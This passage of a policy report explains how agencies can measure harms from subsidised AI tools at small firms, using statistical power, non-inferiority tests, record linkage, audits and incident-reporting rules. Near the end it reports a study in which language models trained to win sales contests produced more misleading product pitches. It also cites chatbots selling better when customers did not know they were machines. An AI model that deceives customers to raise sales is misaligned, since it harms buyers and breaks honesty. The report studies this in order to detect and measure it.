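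A lottery could have supported all of these measurements. Lemmers and his colleagues added employment records to the Dutch lottery more than a decade later, because the government still had a list of who had won and who had lost. Complaint files could have been added in the same way. An agency that awards AI subsidies by lottery doesn't need to foresee every harm at the start, as long as it keeps a list of all applicants with their business numbers and doesn't give the losers the tool a few months later. A cut-off score offers the same flexibility for firms near the pass mark.

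With a pipeline design, an agency can look only for harms that appear before the late joiners get the tool. It would probably detect a rise in complaints within three months, but it might miss the loss of a receptionist's job in the second year. Comparing finishers with dropouts would be dangerous when evaluating AI. If Marlow's agent misquoted prices and the owner cancelled it, Marlow would count as a dropout. The evaluator would then be comparing the finishers with firms the tool had harmed, so greater harm to the dropouts would make the tool look better.

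Job losses are the harm that matching is most likely to hide, because ambitious firms are more likely both to apply for support and to hire. Matching is less likely to hide misquoted prices, because an owner's ambition has less effect on whether a phone agent gives the right price, though careful owners may both choose better tools and check them more often. A simple count is enough to attribute some events to the tool, because they can't happen without it. For example, only a firm with an AI agent can lose a day's bookings because the agent's vendor has gone offline.

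All of these designs compare one firm with another, so if Marlow's agent wins a competitor's customers and the competitor cuts a job, the designs don't count that job as a loss. If the competitor is in the comparison group, its loss even makes the program look better.

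## How many firms it takes to detect a harm

Even a well-run lottery is no use if too few firms enter it. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends mostly on the number of firms and the size of the effect. Harms usually take more firms to detect than benefits, because a good program may help most of its participants while a bad tool seriously hurts only a few percent. Yet subsidy programs for small firms have often attracted only a fraction of the applicants their evaluators expected.

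### Trials that ran out of firms

Britain's Flexible AI Upskilling Fund, a pilot that paid half the cost of staff courses, began as a randomized trial. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned to fund 2,000 of an expected 4,000 applications from small firms in professional and business services. It had assumed that 1 percent of the sector's small firms would apply, but about 0.1 percent did, according to DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026). After a six-week extension DSIT still had only 553 applicants, and it dropped the trial because it could not have detected an effect with so few firms. It approved 327 firms, of which 181 claimed their money, and spent £381,096 of the £7.4 million budget.

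The fund probably lost some of those claims because of the extension. Firms that had applied early had to wait until the longer window closed, and some grant agreements went out only in October. By then some firms had paid for the course themselves or no longer needed it.

DSIT has set aside money for evaluation until 2027, and a phase measuring the fund's impact is still to come. At the end of May 2026, the government's page for the evaluation listed only the first report, which covers how the fund worked and where firms stood at the start. The questions for the impact phase cover productivity, training and whether employees had "positive outcomes", but not customers or lost jobs. The 226 applicants that DSIT turned down could serve as a comparison group, though some of them paid for the training themselves.

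Grow with AI, an earlier Greater London Authority trial in the Business Basics portfolio, tested events, one-to-one advice and vouchers. The team set out to recruit 500 retail and hospitality businesses over two years, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Lessons on designing tech RCTs with SMEs* (2022). Recruitment was difficult from the start in 2019, and Brexit and the pandemic later made it harder. Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha report in *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority* that the final sample was too small for robust statistical analysis.

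Firms in the two supported groups did more to adopt AI than firms that got only written information. Attitudes toward AI worsened in all the groups during the trial. The cause might be bad experiences with the tools, which firms told interviewers were less ready to use than the organizers had expected, or it might be the pandemic, but the trial had too few firms to tell. Valero and colleagues suspect that the support did not match what the businesses cared about most. The end date of another British trial of ways to encourage small firms to adopt AI has moved from December 2026 to December 2027, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

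In Be the Business Digital, another Business Basics project, relationship managers at Lloyds Bank were supposed to steer their small-business clients to a website about choosing software. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Be the Business Digital* (2022) reports that, after a pilot in which only two of ten invited firms completed the first survey, the evaluators took the sensible precaution of writing down what they would do if recruitment fell short. They would run a trial with three groups if they had 500 firms and 100 managers, run one with two groups if they had 350 firms and 55 managers, and abandon the trial below that. They recruited 160 firms through 43 managers, so they abandoned it.

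The replacement was a before-and-after comparison, supported by a difference-in-differences analysis that used firms from a market-research panel. Only 31 of the 160 Lloyds clients gave usable answers to both surveys. They reported about two fewer steps toward adopting software than before the project, a statistically significant fall. This could mean the website did harm, but only 10 percent of the firms said they had used it, and the evaluators thought it more likely that many had just finished a busy spell of buying software when the first survey reached them. Small studies with weak comparisons can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss real harm.

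### Seven trials that never started

*Learning from the experiments that never happened* describes seven randomized trials of matching grants that Campos, Coville and colleagues planned with governments in six African countries but never completed. For most of the programs, they proposed a lottery among eligible applicants, reasonably expecting many firms to apply. In one program, a new minister wanted the grants to serve his industrial policy and stopped the lottery. In others, delays outlasted the evaluation funding, which typically had to be spent within two years.

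The most common obstacle was a lack of applicants. Program staff had every reason to spend their budgets, so when few firms applied, they funded all that qualified. This left no comparison group, which was more damaging than a small sample alone would have been.

*Learning from the experiments that didn't happen*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, describes a program in one country that was already accepting every firm that applied. The researchers tried to create a difference in participation by inviting a random set of firms to an information event. Of the first 377 firms invited, 61 came and 18 signed up for the program.

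The programs caused some of the shortage themselves. One required firms to get a letter from the tax authority showing that they owed no tax. Several reimbursed firms only after they had paid the whole bill, although the grants were partly for firms short of cash. A year after one program's large publicity campaign, a survey of 209 businesses found that none had heard of the program and only 6 percent were both interested and eligible.

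### The formula

An evaluator who wants to know whether a harm is more common among supported firms than among similar unsupported ones is comparing two proportions. For two groups of equal size, the number of firms needed in each is approximately

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the share of firms that suffer the harm without the support, and p₂ is the share with it. The term in square brackets measures how much the two shares would vary by chance from one sample to the next. The divisor is the square of the difference the evaluator hopes to detect, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of firms needed.

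The two z values depend on how much error the evaluator will tolerate. At the usual 5 percent significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and a study of a harmless program will raise a false alarm one time in 20. At 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84, and a study of a harmful program will miss the harm one time in five. At 90 percent power, z₂ is 1.28.

Take a harm like Marlow Heating's misquoted prices. Suppose that in a normal year 2 percent of heating firms have at least one upheld complaint about a wrong price, and that AI phone agents raise this to 4 percent. Adding 1.96 and 0.84 and squaring the sum gives 7.84. The expression in square brackets is 0.0196 plus 0.0384, or 0.058, and the squared difference is 0.0004. Multiplying 7.84 by 0.058 and dividing by 0.0004 gives about 1,140 firms in each group, or nearly 2,300 altogether.

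Uptake is much easier to study than harm. If a program raised the share of firms using AI from 20 to 35 percent, about 135 firms in each group would be enough to detect the increase. A trial large enough to show that a subsidy raises uptake can easily be too small to detect harm from the subsidized tool.

### Firms that never use the support

The calculation assumes that every firm offered an agent uses it. Evaluators also have to count the firms that never use theirs, as the Dutch voucher researchers did, and this makes the measured effect smaller.

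Suppose 55 percent of the firms offered support use it, which was the share of approved firms that claimed from the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund. The harm rate among all firms offered support is then 3.1 percent, the weighted average of 4 percent among users and 2 percent among the rest. The gap between the groups shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.1, and the number of firms needed in each group rises to about 3,200. That number rises further if comparison firms buy the tool with their own money.

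| Share of supported firms using the tool | Share of comparison firms using it | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1,140 |
| 55% | 0% | 3,200 |
| 31% | 0% | 9,200 |
| 55% | 15% | 6,400 |

The 31 percent in the table comes from Africa, where 51 of 165 firms with approved projects had completed them by September 2012. Campos and colleagues calculated that a study designed to detect a 20 percent rise in turnover would need 786 firms with full use of the grants and 8,168 with 31 percent use, far more than any of the programs could have supplied.

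If DSIT had awarded all 2,000 grants as planned, with 2,000 unfunded applicants for comparison, and 55 percent of the winners had used the money, its trial would have had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the harm rate from 2 to 4 percent. Comparing the 327 approved firms with the 226 rejected ones would have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the same increase.

### What zero incidents can rule out

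An agency with a small program may find nothing to report even if the true rate of serious incidents is well above zero. If DSIT had checked all 181 firms it paid and found none, for example, that could have been by chance, because an uncommon harm is quite likely not to show up in a group that small.

If each firm has a chance p of an incident, the chance that all 181 avoid one is (1 − p)¹⁸¹. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest rate that the evaluator can't reasonably exclude. The answer is close to 3 divided by the number of firms, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 181 firms, that is about 1.7 percent. At that rate, about 1,700 of the 100,000 businesses that the US Small Business Administration hopes to reach with its AI credits would have an incident.

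The rule works only if the agency has checked every firm it counts. Of the 327 firms that DSIT approved, 73 answered its survey. If none of those had reported an incident, the limit would be 4.1 percent, or higher if firms that had incidents were less willing to reply. The rule also assumes that incidents at different firms are independent. A vendor's collapse would affect all its customers on the same day, so 181 firms that use one vendor's agent and have had no outage are closer to a single observation than to 181.

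### "No significant harm"

Suppose an evaluator compares 181 firms that use phone agents with 181 that don't. Seven firms in the first group and four in the second have had an upheld complaint. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is not statistically significant, so the evaluator might well report finding no significant harm. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.9 points lower to 5.2 points higher, so the results are consistent with the agents slightly reducing complaints or more than tripling them. Even if the agents had doubled the rate from 2 to 4 percent, an evaluator comparing this many firms would find no significant difference about four times in five.

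Large programs can produce small studies too. During the pandemic, 3,005 business leaders joined England's Small Business Leadership Programme. The consultancy Technopolis evaluated it for BEIS, then the business department. The *Evaluation of the Small Business Leadership Programme* (2022) based its comparisons on telephone surveys of 120 participants and 100 matched firms. These samples were large enough to show that participants were more likely to have taken steps to improve their productivity, but they would have detected a doubling of a harm from 2 to 4 percent of firms only about one time in seven.

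A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the program. It starts by assuming that the harm is at least as large as a stated margin, and the program passes only if the evidence rules that out. In practice, the whole confidence interval for the harm must lie below the margin. An ordinary test starts by assuming no harm, so a program can pass because the study was too small to detect one. Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the standard one.

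With a margin of 2 points, the study of 181 firms fails because its interval reaches 5.2 points. If the agents have no effect and both groups have a 2 percent complaint rate, a study needs about 770 firms in each group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a rise of 2 points. Ruling out a rise of 1 point with the same probability takes about 3,100 in each group. Some past evaluations would have passed a test of this kind. For example, the official records on Help to Grow: Management rule out a 2 percent fall in employment but not a 1 percent fall.

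If the margin is too wide, the test is worthless. Among 100,000 subsidized businesses, even a rise of 1 percentage point means 1,000 more firms whose customers have cause to complain. The agency should publish the margin and the reasons for it before it has any results, and preferably should not set the margin alone, since it has an interest in passing the test.

Low use of the agent makes an ordinary study less likely to detect an effect, but it makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If only half the supported firms use the agent, the two groups can look similar even if the agent causes harm. One safeguard is to shrink the margin in proportion to use. With 55 percent use, a 2-point margin for firms that use the agent becomes 1.1 points for all firms offered it, and the study needs about 2,500 firms in each group.

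### Checking more than once

An agency that checks for harm every quarter can catch a problem such as misquoted prices without waiting two years, but each check is another chance to mistake random variation for harm. If a tool is harmless and the agency tests the accumulated data ten times at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance that at least one test shows a statistically significant harm is about 19 percent. The chance would be 40 percent if each test used separate data, but each quarterly test reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

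This matters for a *trigger*, a result, chosen in advance, that requires the program to investigate, change or stop. A trigger based on uncorrected quarterly tests would go off in about a fifth of harmless programs, and officials would soon learn to ignore it.

Sequential methods avoid this by using stricter thresholds at each check, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole study stays at 5 percent. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold every time. With five checks, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than 1.6 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts strict and relaxes, with a threshold of about 0.0005 percent at the first of five checks and 4.1 percent at the last.

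Medical trials often use the O'Brien–Fleming rule to test for a benefit, because it prevents researchers from declaring success too early and adds only about 3 percent to the sample. It suits harm poorly because an agency would need overwhelming evidence to act in the first months. Pocock's rule reacts sooner but needs a maximum sample about 23 percent larger, which raises the 1,140 firms in each group to about 1,400. A serious harm would usually show up before the study reached that number. Both rules assume evenly spaced checks. If firms join a program in uneven waves, evaluators can instead decide how much of the 5 percent to use by each date.

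### Ways to need fewer firms, and what they cost

Lowering the barriers to applying is the most direct way to get a bigger sample. One African program halved the annual turnover it required of applicants, from about $60,000 to $30,000, and raised the government's share of the cost, and applications rose dramatically. The sample then shifts toward smaller and probably more fragile firms, which may suffer different harms, but the people running a small-business subsidy ought to know about those firms anyway.

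Agencies can also pool their results. Six programs, each with 190 supported firms and 190 comparison firms, together have the 1,140 in each group that none has alone. Evaluators should compare firms within each program first and then combine the differences, because builders and accountants, for example, start with different complaint rates. Pooling works only if the programs share measures, so that "upheld complaint" means the same thing in Ontario as in Quebec. Agencies therefore have to agree on definitions before any of them signs its first grant, and each has to give up some of its own questions.

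Pooling can also hide one harmful program among harmless ones. Suppose the tools are harmless in five of the six programs but raise the complaint rate from 2 to 8 percent in the sixth. The average rise is only 1 point, which the pooled study would miss about two times in three. The sixth program's own study, with 190 firms in each group, would have about a three in four chance of detecting its 6-point rise. Agencies that pool results should therefore also publish each program's figures.

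Counting customer calls instead of firms can reduce the number of firms needed even further. Marlow handles about 100 calls a day, and an evaluator could check a sample of them against later invoices. Suppose the agent misquotes the price on 4 percent of calls and human staff do so on 2 percent. If every call were independent, 1,140 calls on each side would be enough to detect the difference. But calls to one firm are not independent, because the same agent answers them all from the same price list. The standard correction multiplies the number of calls by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls checked per firm and ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how alike calls to the same firm are. With 100 calls per firm and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is nearly 6, so the study needs about 6,800 calls on each side, which could come from 68 firms per side.

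Someone would still have to check 13,600 calls, which at ten minutes each would take well over 2,000 hours, and the evaluator would need permission to handle the recordings. ρ is a guess until somebody measures it. If it were 0.2, the study would need about 240 firms in each group.

Counting workers helps much less. Marlow has four phone workers, and one owner decides what happens to all of them. If ρ is 0.5, which seems plausible for a decision like that, the four provide only as much information as 1.6 independent workers.

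Following firms for longer reduces the number needed, because rare events have more time to happen. If the yearly complaint rates stay at 2 and 4 percent, about 6 percent of firms in one group and 11.5 percent in the other will have had at least one complaint after three years. The study then needs about 390 firms in each group, roughly a third of the number needed for one year. But the result arrives two years later, perhaps after the vendor has replaced the product, and comparison firms may adopt agents in the meantime. If Canada comes close to its target of 60 percent adoption by 2034, firms without AI will become hard to find.

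A program that can do none of this could still accept a higher risk of false alarms. At a 10 percent significance level, the original study needs about 900 firms in each group instead of 1,140. The 5 percent convention developed mainly to stop researchers from announcing benefits that don't exist. When the test is for harm, a false alarm may mean only that the agency spends a few weeks investigating a sound product, while a missed harm leaves customers paying the wrong price for as long as the subsidy lasts.

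## Where the data come from and what each source misses

A program can draw on reports from the funded firms, surveys, administrative data (records kept for another purpose, such as tax, payroll or complaint files), or direct checks by its own staff or contractors. Even with a large sample, each source misses a harm unless someone notices and records it, and some of the people who could record it have good reasons not to.

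| Source | Who records the harm | How soon | Cost to the program | Who gains by staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own report | The owner or bookkeeper, sometimes with the vendor | On the due date, often a year or more later | Low, because the firm does the work | The firm and the vendor |
| Survey | An interviewer, from the respondent's memory | Weeks or months | Moderate, and higher with every follow-up call | The firm, if the firm is the respondent |
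| Administrative data | Tax offices, payroll departments, complaint bodies | Months to several years | High to set up, then low per firm | A firm that underreports to the tax office |
| Direct check | An auditor or tester | Days | High per firm | The agency, if the results embarrass it |

### What funded firms report

Japan relies on firms' reports on a very large scale. Its IT introduction subsidy helps small firms buy software. In 2026 the government renamed it the Digitalization and AI Introduction Subsidy, according to *『デジタル化・AI導入補助金2026』の概要* (2026), a summary from the country's small-business agency (中小企業庁). The agency counted 51,889 approved applications in the 2022 round and 59,118 in the next, far too many for officials to check in person.

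Each firm later reports its sales, costs, headcount, working hours and wages, and proves that it still uses the software. In the program's ordinary track, the registered IT provider that supported the purchase confirms the report before the firm files it. If Marlow Heating joined such a program and the form had a line for wrongly quoted prices, the provider of its phone agent would see Marlow's answer before the government did.

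The reports also arrive late. Firms that bought security software with 2025 grants file their first-year figures between April 2027 and January 2028, under the revised application rules in サービス等生産性向上ＩＴ導入支援事業事務局's *ＩＴ導入補助金２０２５ 公募要領* (2025).

Many of the figures are wrong when firms submit them. The program office's checklist for firms, IT導入補助金's *効果報告提出前の最終チェックシート*, covers the six most common mistakes. These include entering the vendor's figures instead of the firm's own and miscounting employees, hours or pay.

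Small errors of this kind can be larger than the effect that officials want to measure. Suppose Marlow has sales of $2.4 million and costs of $1.4 million, and its 20 employees work 1,800 hours a year each. Its gross profit per hour is $27.78. If the owner enters 1,600 contracted hours instead of the hours people worked, the figure becomes $31.25, an apparent gain of 12.5 percent that comes only from the hours entered. Japan's finance ministry (財務省) reviewed what appears to be the same subsidy when its target was a 3 percent rise in productivity after one year. It told the economy ministry to insist on the reports and to penalize firms that did not file them. The economy ministry replied that it already sent reminders and would look for ways to raise the filing rate.

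Buyers and sellers have little reason to report a false claim when both profit from it. In 2024 Japan's Board of Audit, which checks government spending, found that vendors had passed money back to some recipients of the IT subsidy, so the firms had claimed costs they did not bear. A firm that admits this has to refund the subsidy with an extra charge of 10.95 percent a year, according to IT導入補助金's *受領した補助金の自主返還について*, the program's page on voluntary repayment. In South Korea, officials found fraudulent claims involving 112 companies that received smart manufacturing support in 2024, some of them with side agreements between supplier and customer. The officials asked for investigations of 17 suppliers and nine manufacturers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Supplier Companies and Small Manufacturers Referred for Investigation Over Fraudulent Subsidy Claims*.

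### The Japanese audit of 220 projects

The clearest evidence on honest error comes from a sister scheme, the Monozukuri subsidy, which helps small firms buy equipment. Recipients must keep the lowest wage at the subsidized site at least 30 yen an hour above the regional minimum. After the grant, they submit six reports with copies of their wage ledgers. A federation of small-business associations runs the scheme and checks the reports.

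In October 2026 the Board of Audit published a check of 614 reports from 220 projects, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 described in *ものづくり補助金の賃上げ要件、30事業で未達を見逃し* (2026). Firms had misreported their lowest wage in 56 projects, about a quarter of the sample. In 30 of those, the firm had broken the wage rule and the federation had passed it anyway. One construction company reported a lowest wage of 1,135 yen, above the 927 yen it needed, but it had left out a fixed-term employee who earned 900 yen.

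The federation had the ledgers on file, but they did not show which site each employee worked at or whether the pay was hourly or monthly, and the federation had not asked for records that did. Written guidance did not solve the problem either. The federation had explained the calculation on its website by February 2023, but 39 of the 44 reports that wrongly passed arrived in April 2023 or later.

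Errors also disadvantaged some firms. In 77 projects, the federation measured growth from the wrong starting year. The mistake affected the repayment decision in six of the nine cases where growth mattered. Four firms wrongly escaped repayment, and two were denied an exemption they qualified for.

The Board chose mostly larger projects, so its 14 percent failure rate can't simply be applied to all 38,926 projects in the scheme. The rate is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to measure harm by asking firms, because these firms were answering a factual question about wages, with the documents attached and money at stake. Firms have no comparable records of misled customers. The workers the firms left out, such as those on fixed-term contracts, are also probably among the first to lose their jobs when a firm automates.

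### Surveys against census records

A survey can ask about things that ledgers don't record, such as whether staff could still take bookings by hand. But the answers depend on who is asked and what they are asked to estimate. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of advice centers supported by the US Commerce Department, surveys its clients some months after a project. It asks how much the help added to their sales, savings and investment, and how many jobs it created or retained. In a typical recent year, clients reported a total of more than 100,000 such jobs.

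Each client has to guess what would have happened without the help. The job total, like Ottawa's, counts only gains. If Marlow took part and let two phone workers go, the survey would even count their wages as a benefit, under cost savings.

Economists have studied the same program through confidential census records. Jarmin (1999) linked a list of clients to the Census Bureau's data on factories in *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension on Productivity Growth*. From 1987 to 1992, labor productivity grew 3.4 to 16 percent more at client plants than at similar plants, depending on the method. Lipscomb, Youtie and colleagues (2015) covered later years in *Evaluating the Long-Term Effect of NIST MEP Services on Establishment Performance*. They found the most consistent productivity gains at plants with fewer than 20 employees, and a better survival rate among clients generally.

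The census studies support the survey's general finding that the program helps manufacturers, but they don't confirm its count of jobs. Productivity per worker rises when a plant makes more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer people, so a 10 percent gain is compatible with job losses. The comparison plants may also have had less ambitious managers, which could explain part of the gain. The census records do cover plants whose owners would never have returned the questionnaire, including those that closed.

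Survey nonresponse distorts a count of harm more than it distorts an average. Suppose phone agents have misquoted prices at 40 of the 1,000 firms using them. If 39 percent of all the firms answer a survey, as in Help to Grow: Management, but only 20 percent of those 40 do, the survey will show eight cases among 390 firms, or about 2 percent, when the true rate is 4 percent. Surveying customers or former employees avoids some of this bias, since they gain nothing from protecting the firm, but the program first needs a way to reach them.

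### Linking the grant list to official records

Record linkage joins a program's list of firms to records that other organizations already hold. The Dutch voucher researchers did this more than a decade after their lottery. Linkage takes several steps, and a mistake in an early one usually can't be fixed later.

The program first needs an identifier that the other body also uses, such as a company number, a payroll reference or a tax number. Names aren't enough, because Marlow Heating may trade under one name and pay staff under another, and a different firm may use the same two names. The program needs identifiers for rejected applicants too.

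The program also needs permission to consult these files, so a clause in the grant agreement should name the files, the purposes, the number of years and the people who will see the data. The phrase "evaluation purposes" is too vague to persuade a complaints body to open its files in 2029. The application form should include the same clause, because rejected applicants never sign a grant agreement. In some countries the legal basis for sharing may be a statute rather than the firm's consent, but firms should still be told about the sharing.

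The statistical office then matches the two lists, first on the identifier and then on name and postcode for the firms left over. Good evaluations, such as the Help to Grow and Dutch ones, match more than 90 percent of firms. The missing firms still matter when harm is rare. If 2 percent of the matched firms in a 92 percent match have an upheld complaint, but 10 percent of the unmatched ones do, the rate across all firms is 2.6 percent. False matches mix unrelated firms' records into both groups, which shrinks any measured difference between them. A program should therefore publish the match rate for supported and comparison firms separately.

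Researchers analyze the matched file in a secure setting. The statistical office replaces names with codes and checks every table before release. To protect firms and customers, it withholds small numbers, typically any cell with fewer than about ten firms. A program with 181 users and three serious incidents may not be allowed to publish the number of incidents. Its officials also can't learn which firms had them, so they can't warn the owners even when the linked data show that a tool is harmful.

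The records also arrive slowly. The Help to Grow evaluation had to use turnover data about three years old. Payroll files usually arrive sooner because employers file them around each payday, and they would be the first place to look for lost jobs. Layoff notices arrive sooner still but cover only large cuts at larger employers.

Official registers omit many of the smallest firms. Britain's main business register covers firms registered for value-added tax or payroll tax, so it may not include a self-employed heating engineer with no staff and sales below the £90,000 value-added tax threshold. In the United States, businesses have to sign up to the federal contracting register, SAM.gov, and those without experience of government work are often missing, according to *AI in Small Business Contracting* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.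 A program for very small firms needs to know how many of its clients are missing from a register before relying on it.

### A pilot that could not be followed up

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) ran its Community Navigator Pilot Program from December 2021 to May 2024. The SBA awarded $99.9 million to 51 organizations, called hubs, which worked with more than 450 smaller groups to advise business owners its usual services did not reach. GAO's *Small Business Pilot Program* (2025) examined what the agency could say about the results.

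Of 18 participating organizations that GAO interviewed, 13 had trouble collecting client data, and 10 of those said that the intake form asked for potentially sensitive information. One said that asking for a Social Security or taxpayer number implied that someone would check the client's tax records. Record linkage requires that number. A sole proprietor's business number is often a Social Security number, and 37 percent of the clients already in business were sole proprietors, so the clients a program most wants to track may be the least willing to provide the number.

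The SBA made some questions voluntary, and many clients skipped them. It had no answer on disability for 24 percent of counseling clients and none on sexual orientation or gender identity for 75 percent. Group training made up 87 percent of service hours, but GAO could not identify the individuals who attended, so nobody can now trace them through official files.

The SBA chose 11 performance measures, including growth in clients' revenue and employment, but it could not attribute growth in either to the program. It had no measure for outreach, one of the program's main purposes. Staff told GAO that adding measures during the pilot was not feasible. In September 2024 the SBA hired a contractor to evaluate the program's outcomes, but by February 2025 it had canceled the contract because officials believed the work would conflict with new executive orders on diversity programs. GAO recommended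 that the SBA evaluate the program, and the agency agreed.

A program can't stop a later government from canceling an evaluation, but if the program collects identifiers and permission from the start, other researchers can still do the evaluation years later.

### Waiting for reports, or going to look

Passive reporting means waiting for someone to report a harm. Medicine has for decades relied on doctors and others to report suspected side effects of drugs this way. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with a fuller count. In the median study, 94 percent of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent. Among studies of specific serious reactions, the median was still 85 percent.

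Doctors usually have little to lose by filing a report, and they have training and a standard form, which Marlow's customers lack. Even at the medical reporting rate, a program whose tools cause 40 incidents would receive only two or three reports on average, with about an 8 percent chance of receiving none.

The number of passive reports is a poor guide to the number of incidents. If three reports come in and the reporting rate is anywhere between 2 and 18 percent, the real number of incidents is between about 17 and 150. Trends are also hard to interpret, because an agency that advertises its complaints line could double its reports in a month without a single extra incident. Passive reports are still useful because they cost little to collect, they can come from any firm, and one detailed account of an agent inventing a call-out fee can reveal a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

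Active checking starts from a random sample. Suppose the 40 harmed firms are among 1,000 in the program. An auditor who picks 100 firms at random and compares their quotes with their invoices would expect to find four with misquoted prices. Finding four would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 10 percent, or roughly 11 to 99 firms in the program. A sample of 400 would narrow that to between 23 and 64 firms. Unlike the range from passive reports, this one depends on the sample size, which the agency controls.

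A three-hour check at $60 an hour would cost $180, most of the $250 in credits that a business receives under the SBA's AI program. Checking every business would be unreasonable, but 400 checks would cost $72,000, about 0.3 percent of the program's $25 million.

It is often best to combine a cheap source, such as firms' own reports, with an expensive one, such as agency checks. Suppose all 1,000 firms file a short report and 20 admit to a problem. The agency then checks 100 of the 980 that reported none and finds five with problems. That suggests 49 hidden cases and a total of 69, which would mean that less than a third of the firms with problems reported them. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 36 to 131 total cases, but it gives the agency an idea of how much the reports miss. The agency can repeat the exercise every year to see whether reporting is getting better or the tools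 are getting worse.

The sample has to be random to show how common a problem is. The Japanese auditors chose large projects, which makes sense for recovering money but not for that purpose. Firms must also agree to checks in advance, and a firm that knows the date can tidy its files. Test calls avoid this because the firm can't tell which callers are testers. Someone outside the agency that runs the subsidy should do the checking, because the agency would otherwise have to report bad news about its own program.

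### What AI incident rules would record

Subsidy programs cannot rely on the AI incident reports that several governments have begun to require. As of late 2026, none of the main rules would reliably capture a harm at a firm like Marlow.

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) comes closest in subject matter. It lists 29 items that a report might contain, seven of them mandatory, so that countries can compare incidents. Its definition of an incident covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of labor and other rights, and harm to property or communities. A wrong price would fit only under a loose reading. More importantly, the framework is a template and does not require anyone to file a report.

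Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to report a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days and within ten if someone may have died as a result. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to delay them, so the reporting duty will cover little until the new dates. The rules will apply to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028.

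An agent that books boiler repairs isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 73 would not apply even if the agent told a caller with a carbon monoxide leak to wait until Thursday and the caller died. Other laws might apply. After 2027, Article 73 would apply to software that an EU heating company used to rank job applicants, if that software seriously harmed someone's rights. It would not cover an ordinary dismissal after automation.

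California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These incidents include theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, when either leads to injury. The law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Marlow's agent may well run on one of these developers' models, but neither law requires the developer to report missed bookings or lost jobs at a customer's customer.

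U.S. federal agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their own AI uses. These inventories leave out AI used by the firms that agencies subsidize, and GAO found that the SBA had not consistently published its inventory.

A subsidy program therefore has to write its own reporting rule. The grant agreement could list a few events (a quote that the firm did not honor, a day without bookings, a job cut after the firm adopted the tool) and require both the firm and the vendor to report them within a fixed time. The reports could use the OECD's reporting items so that other programs can compare results. For a vendor discount, the government could make the same reports a condition of listing the offer on its website, and tell the vendor that the program plans to check a sample of them.

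## Measuring consumer deception

Subsidized AI can lead to two kinds of deception. In *customer deception*, a funded firm's AI misleads the people the firm serves. Marlow Heating's phone agent might quote $90 for a call-out that the firm bills at $120, tell a caller that a refundable deposit is non-refundable, or let callers believe they are talking to a person. A firm might also use AI to write fake customer reviews. In *vendor deception*, the company selling the AI misleads the funded firm, for example by telling Marlow's owner that the agent never gets a price wrong.

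Vendor deception can cause customer deception, because an owner who trusts the vendor has no reason to check the quotes. A program still needs different evidence for each. Marlow's owner has good reason to complain about being deceived by the vendor, but profits from customer deception, at least for a while, and may not know about it.

### Why sales figures miss it

When a business successfully deceives customers, the gains appear in its accounts as revenue. Suppose ten callers book after the agent quotes $90, but only six would have booked at the true price of $120. Marlow bills all ten the full price and takes $1,200 instead of $720. This raises its turnover and output per worker, which evaluations of business support usually track. Hiding the AI can also increase sales. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites a field experiment on loan renewals in which chatbots sold as well as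 proficient workers when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine. Telling customers at the start cut purchases by about 80 percent.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win customers also makes it mislead them. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from the Amazon descriptions of 1,024 electronics products. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personas, who each read two pitches for the same product, explained their thinking and picked one. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the models to imitate the pitches that most customers picked. The other, text feedback, also taught them to predict the customers' reasons.

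El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products. They used GPT-4o to flag pitches that misrepresented the product. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

| Model and training method | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
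|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

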